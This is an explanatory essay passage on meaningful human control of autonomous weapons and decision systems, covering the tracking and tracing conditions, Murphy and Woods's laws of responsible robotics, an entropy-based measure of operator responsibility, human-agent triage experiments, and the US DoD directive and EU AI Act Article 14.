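The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may hold them to account for those effects. The condition is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash goes back to his decision to drink.

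Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this case passes both their tests for meaningful human control. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands the weapon and is plainly guilty. Meaningful human control therefore doesn't make a system's conduct good.

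A better-intentioned organisation can fail the tracing test. Its programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that duty but overestimate the machine because they have too little training. As a result, no single person both understands the machine's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Training commanders is part of the remedy, though there may be a limit to what it can do. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to judge, among other things, its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, how fast the staff could switch it off and whether the enemy could tamper with it.

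### When the operator cannot intervene

A system can apparently meet both conditions while the person at the controls has no real chance to intervene. Imagine a hospital program that allocates beds at night according to rules written by the medical director, who understands the program well and accepts that families may demand an explanation from her. A nurse watches the decisions on a screen and may cancel any of them, but one arrives every four seconds, so he contributes almost nothing. The program still tracks the director's reasons, and its actions trace back to her understanding.

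The definition allows this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, and they accept that a system may track the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's. They can reply that the director is the right person to answer for the beds, so nothing is missing. They also present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, which leaves room for further conditions.

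The reply works if everyone treats the director as the responsible person. But the hospital could advertise "human control", point to the nurse, and blame him when a patient dies. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes how this can happen with drone swarms in disaster work. Organisations turn a principle such as meaningful human control into checklists and audit trails, which the operator sees as prompts to confirm. The operator may then remain formally responsible but lose any practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

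In addition to the two conditions, the hospital should record who checks each decision that someone is supposed to check, and how much time they have. It should not hold them responsible for more than they could have caught. The engineers on the HAVEit project similarly wanted responsibility to match ability, authority and control.

### Laws for the people who deploy robots

In 2009 Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods proposed three "laws of responsible robotics" that put the first duty on people like the one who decided to give the nurse four seconds. Murphy and Woods meant them to replace the three laws in Isaac Asimov's stories, which had come to shape what the public expected of robots.

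| | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
|---|---|---|
| **First law** | A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing | People may not deploy a robot unless the people and robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics |
| **Second law** | A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law | A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles |
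| **Third law** | A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the first two laws | A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that control can pass smoothly to others and the first two laws are respected |

Asimov's first law makes the robot responsible for safety. Murphy and Woods objected that robots could not reliably recognise people or interpret what they were doing. They added that a robot is legally a product, so after an accident people will look for whoever set the robot up wrongly or failed to stop it. The first objection may weaken as robots improve, but the second does not depend on what a robot can do.

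Murphy and Woods's own first law calls for ordinary measures, such as obtaining permits. A team from Carnegie Mellon University neglected to get all the permits it needed before its self-steering car set off across America in 1995, and police stopped the car in Kansas. Robots should also carry recorders, as aircraft do, and respond safely if they lose their radio signal. Murphy and Woods would not excuse a designer who calls an accident unpredictable, because even if the particular disturbance was impossible to foresee, the designer could be sure that there would be disturbances.

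The second law requires a robot to respond to people as their roles warrant, rather than simply obey them. It might ignore a hacker, ask a junior employee to have a superior confirm an order, and acknowledge a patient it passes in a hospital corridor. The third law requires the robot to have enough independence to avoid collisions without asking first, but also to hand over control smoothly, which did not happen on Air France 447. The law still allows designers to prevent a pilot from overriding the computer where a response has to be very fast.

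The first law has a gap where a technology is too new to have standards. The "highest" standards for supervising sixteen AI agents at once may be low or may not exist. Murphy and Woods suggest that developers ask what a group of expert engineers would write about their robot after an accident. This helps a conscientious developer but gives a regulator little to enforce. The law also refers to "a human" in the singular, while a hospital's purchase of a bed-allocation program might involve a board, a supplier and several managers. The tracing condition usefully supplements the law here because it requires the hospital to find one person who understands both the program and their own accountability for it.

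### Measuring a person's influence

A manager who wants to know whether an operator affects the outcome at all could try to measure it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an outcome has several possible values with probabilities *p*, its entropy is

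*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *Z* the action finally taken. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average, for someone who already knows the recommendation. The person's share of causal responsibility is then

*H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

Suppose a machine recommends "act" and "wait" equally often. If the operator always follows it, anyone who knows the recommendation knows what will happen, so the operator's share is 0. Suppose instead that she departs from each recommendation 5 per cent of the time. The final actions still split evenly, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits, so her share is about 0.29.

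| How often she departs from each recommendation | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The share rises quickly because rare departures are hard to predict. When an operator departs from the recommendation 50 per cent of the time, it is no help in predicting what she will do. An operator who always does the opposite scores 0, because the machine's output again determines the result.

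The measure ignores whether an operator's decisions are good. Suppose the machine is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, split evenly between its two recommendations. One operator overrides exactly those 50 and makes no errors. Another overrides 50 cases at random. On average, he corrects two or three of the machine's errors and spoils 47 or 48 correct recommendations, leaving about 95 errors. Both operators score 0.29. The score measures causal influence, so it cannot show who deserves praise or blame.

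Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who has the final word on every attack. They assumed that the operator knows how good the machine is, has independent information, and combines the two perfectly. Even so, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent once the machine was more than twice as good at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero once it was three times as good. A sensible operator will mostly follow a much better classifier, so having the final word changes little. When operator and machine were equally good, the operator's share was 40 to 60 per cent if both were accurate and 60 to 80 per cent if both were poor.

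The share also rose when the operator and the machine's designers disagreed about how bad different mistakes were. With a machine three times as good as the operator, the share rose from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when the operator's and designers' thresholds for attacking differed by a factor of more than ten. An operator who cares much more than the designers about sparing civilians has a reason to overrule even an excellent classifier.

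Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their results support the warning that a final say may mean little, but don't show that it is useless, since an operator who rarely changes the outcome may still prevent a massacre. The model also assumes that people's habits are stable and ignores time pressure, so it gives the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and to one who can only cancel it. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a later demonstration of the measure, leaves more complex automation to future work.

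The measure can be misleading when a company uses it on AI agents. An agent that asks for permission always recommends "approve". If its user refuses one request in a thousand, all the uncertainty about the outcome comes from the user, so the user's share is 1, even though there were only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty to begin with. The company should report the amount of uncertainty as well as the share.

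The formula also attributes the designers' work to the machine. The nurse with four seconds might score close to 0, but that wouldn't mean people had little influence over the beds, because the medical director wrote the rules. A low operator score is a good reason to stop blaming the operator and look for the people who decided what the machine would do.

### Who should make the moral decisions?

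Designers can also divide the work so that people make the decisions that seem to need moral judgement. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways of doing this. Seven health professionals in the Netherlands sorted patients in a simulated pandemic, sending each to intensive care, to a general ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients who waited got worse. The professionals sorted 16 patients alone, then worked with a computer agent under the three arrangements.

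| Arrangement | Who made the moral decisions | What the professionals reported |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The professional, with advice from the agent | They felt in adequate control and strongly responsible for the patients |
| Divided work | The agent passed hard cases to the professional, who could also take over any other patient | They valued being able to overrule it, but most struggled to keep track of all the patients |
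| Autonomous agent | The agent, using values the professional had stated beforehand | They disliked being unable to overrule it and did not feel responsible for its decisions |

Three of the seven professionals preferred the adviser, and two wanted a mixture of the first two arrangements. One said of working with the autonomous agent, "I do not feel part of a team". The agent offered explanations in every arrangement, but the professionals seldom had time for them. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients.

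The study interviewed very few people, and everyone tried the arrangements in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected their answers. Still, some professionals changed their decision when the adviser disagreed, and one explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice came from ten people with no medical expertise, who had sorted the same patients without any limit on beds. The professionals felt in control while deferring to a source they had misunderstood, so a feeling of control is poor evidence that the tracking condition is met.

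The autonomous agent raises a similar doubt, because an agent can follow its user's stated values exactly and still miss a reason the user would have considered important. It gave each patient 1, 2 or 3 points for symptom severity, then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each preference the professional had expressed about age, occupation, sex and children. Patients with 2.5 points or more qualified for intensive care. If a professional had expressed only two preferences, a patient with average symptoms who matched both qualified alongside the severely ill. The score left out general fitness, which the professionals could see on the screen.

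*Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a thesis that used a similar triage task, tested the adviser arrangement with a biased agent. Participants made every decision themselves but did not correct for the bias. The agent gave no explanations, so the experiment does not show whether good ones would have helped.

In a larger follow-up to the 2021 study, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) distinguished subjective control, how far people feel in control, from normative control, whether they can make the team follow official guidelines, and moral control, whether they can make it act on their own values. Participants who received advice from the agent, or who chose which patients to hand to it, felt more engaged, could exercise more control and complied better with the ethical guidelines than those who let it treat everyone. Their compliance matters more than their feelings,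 although, as Van den Bosch and colleagues point out, a team may follow guidelines by coincidence. Participants reported a lighter moral burden when the agent treated everyone, so tired staff might prefer that arrangement for the wrong reason.

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports a similar result from a simulated firefighting task with 72 participants, in which agents decided which choices to make themselves and which to leave to the person. Participants trusted the less autonomous agent more on moral matters, agreed with it more often and had more meaningful human control. All these experiments were simulations with fairly simple agents. The results support leaving moral decisions to people who have time to consider them, but a very busy operator might do worse than a well-tested agent.

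### Two official rules

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its main requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Douer and Meyer). Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include programs that triage emergency patients. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so the two rules apply to different systems.

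The European rule does not yet bind anyone. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates.

| | US directive, as revised in 2023 | EU AI Act |
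|---|---|---|
| **Designers** | Test the weapon realistically, make its status and controls clear to trained operators, and have it stop or ask for input if it cannot keep to the intended time and area | Build the system so that people can oversee it effectively, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system |
| **Deployers** | Train the operators, and get senior officials' approval before development and again before use, unless the weapon is exempt | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need (Article 26) |
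| **Operators** | Use the weapon with appropriate care and obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement | Article 14 sets out what overseers must be able to do, including noticing when they rely on the system too much |

The directive fits the tracking and tracing account fairly well. It requires a weapon to keep to what its commander intended, and the senior review at least identifies officials who reviewed and approved the design. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not define "appropriate". That flexibility is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack and a drone over a city need different kinds of judgement, but it also makes the rule hard to break. One exemption from senior review covers weapons that defend bases and ships under human supervision. A Patriot battery does much the same job, and in 2003 its crew had about a minute to check a computer's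 mistake.

Article 14 deals more directly with the person at the screen. It would count against the hospital in the example, because a nurse with four seconds per decision cannot oversee anything effectively. For systems that use faces or other biological features to identify people at a distance, it generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. These checks add nothing if both people accept whatever the machine reports.

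The article is weakest on over-reliance. It requires providers to help overseers stay aware that they tend to trust the machine too much, but the triage experiments suggest that capable professionals can defer to bad advice while feeling in control throughout. A regulator could also ask for evidence of how well overseers perform. A hospital would report how long its staff had for each decision and how many planted errors they caught. If they caught hardly any, the hospital could give them more time or fewer patients, or accept that the program was making the decisions and name the person who would answer for it.
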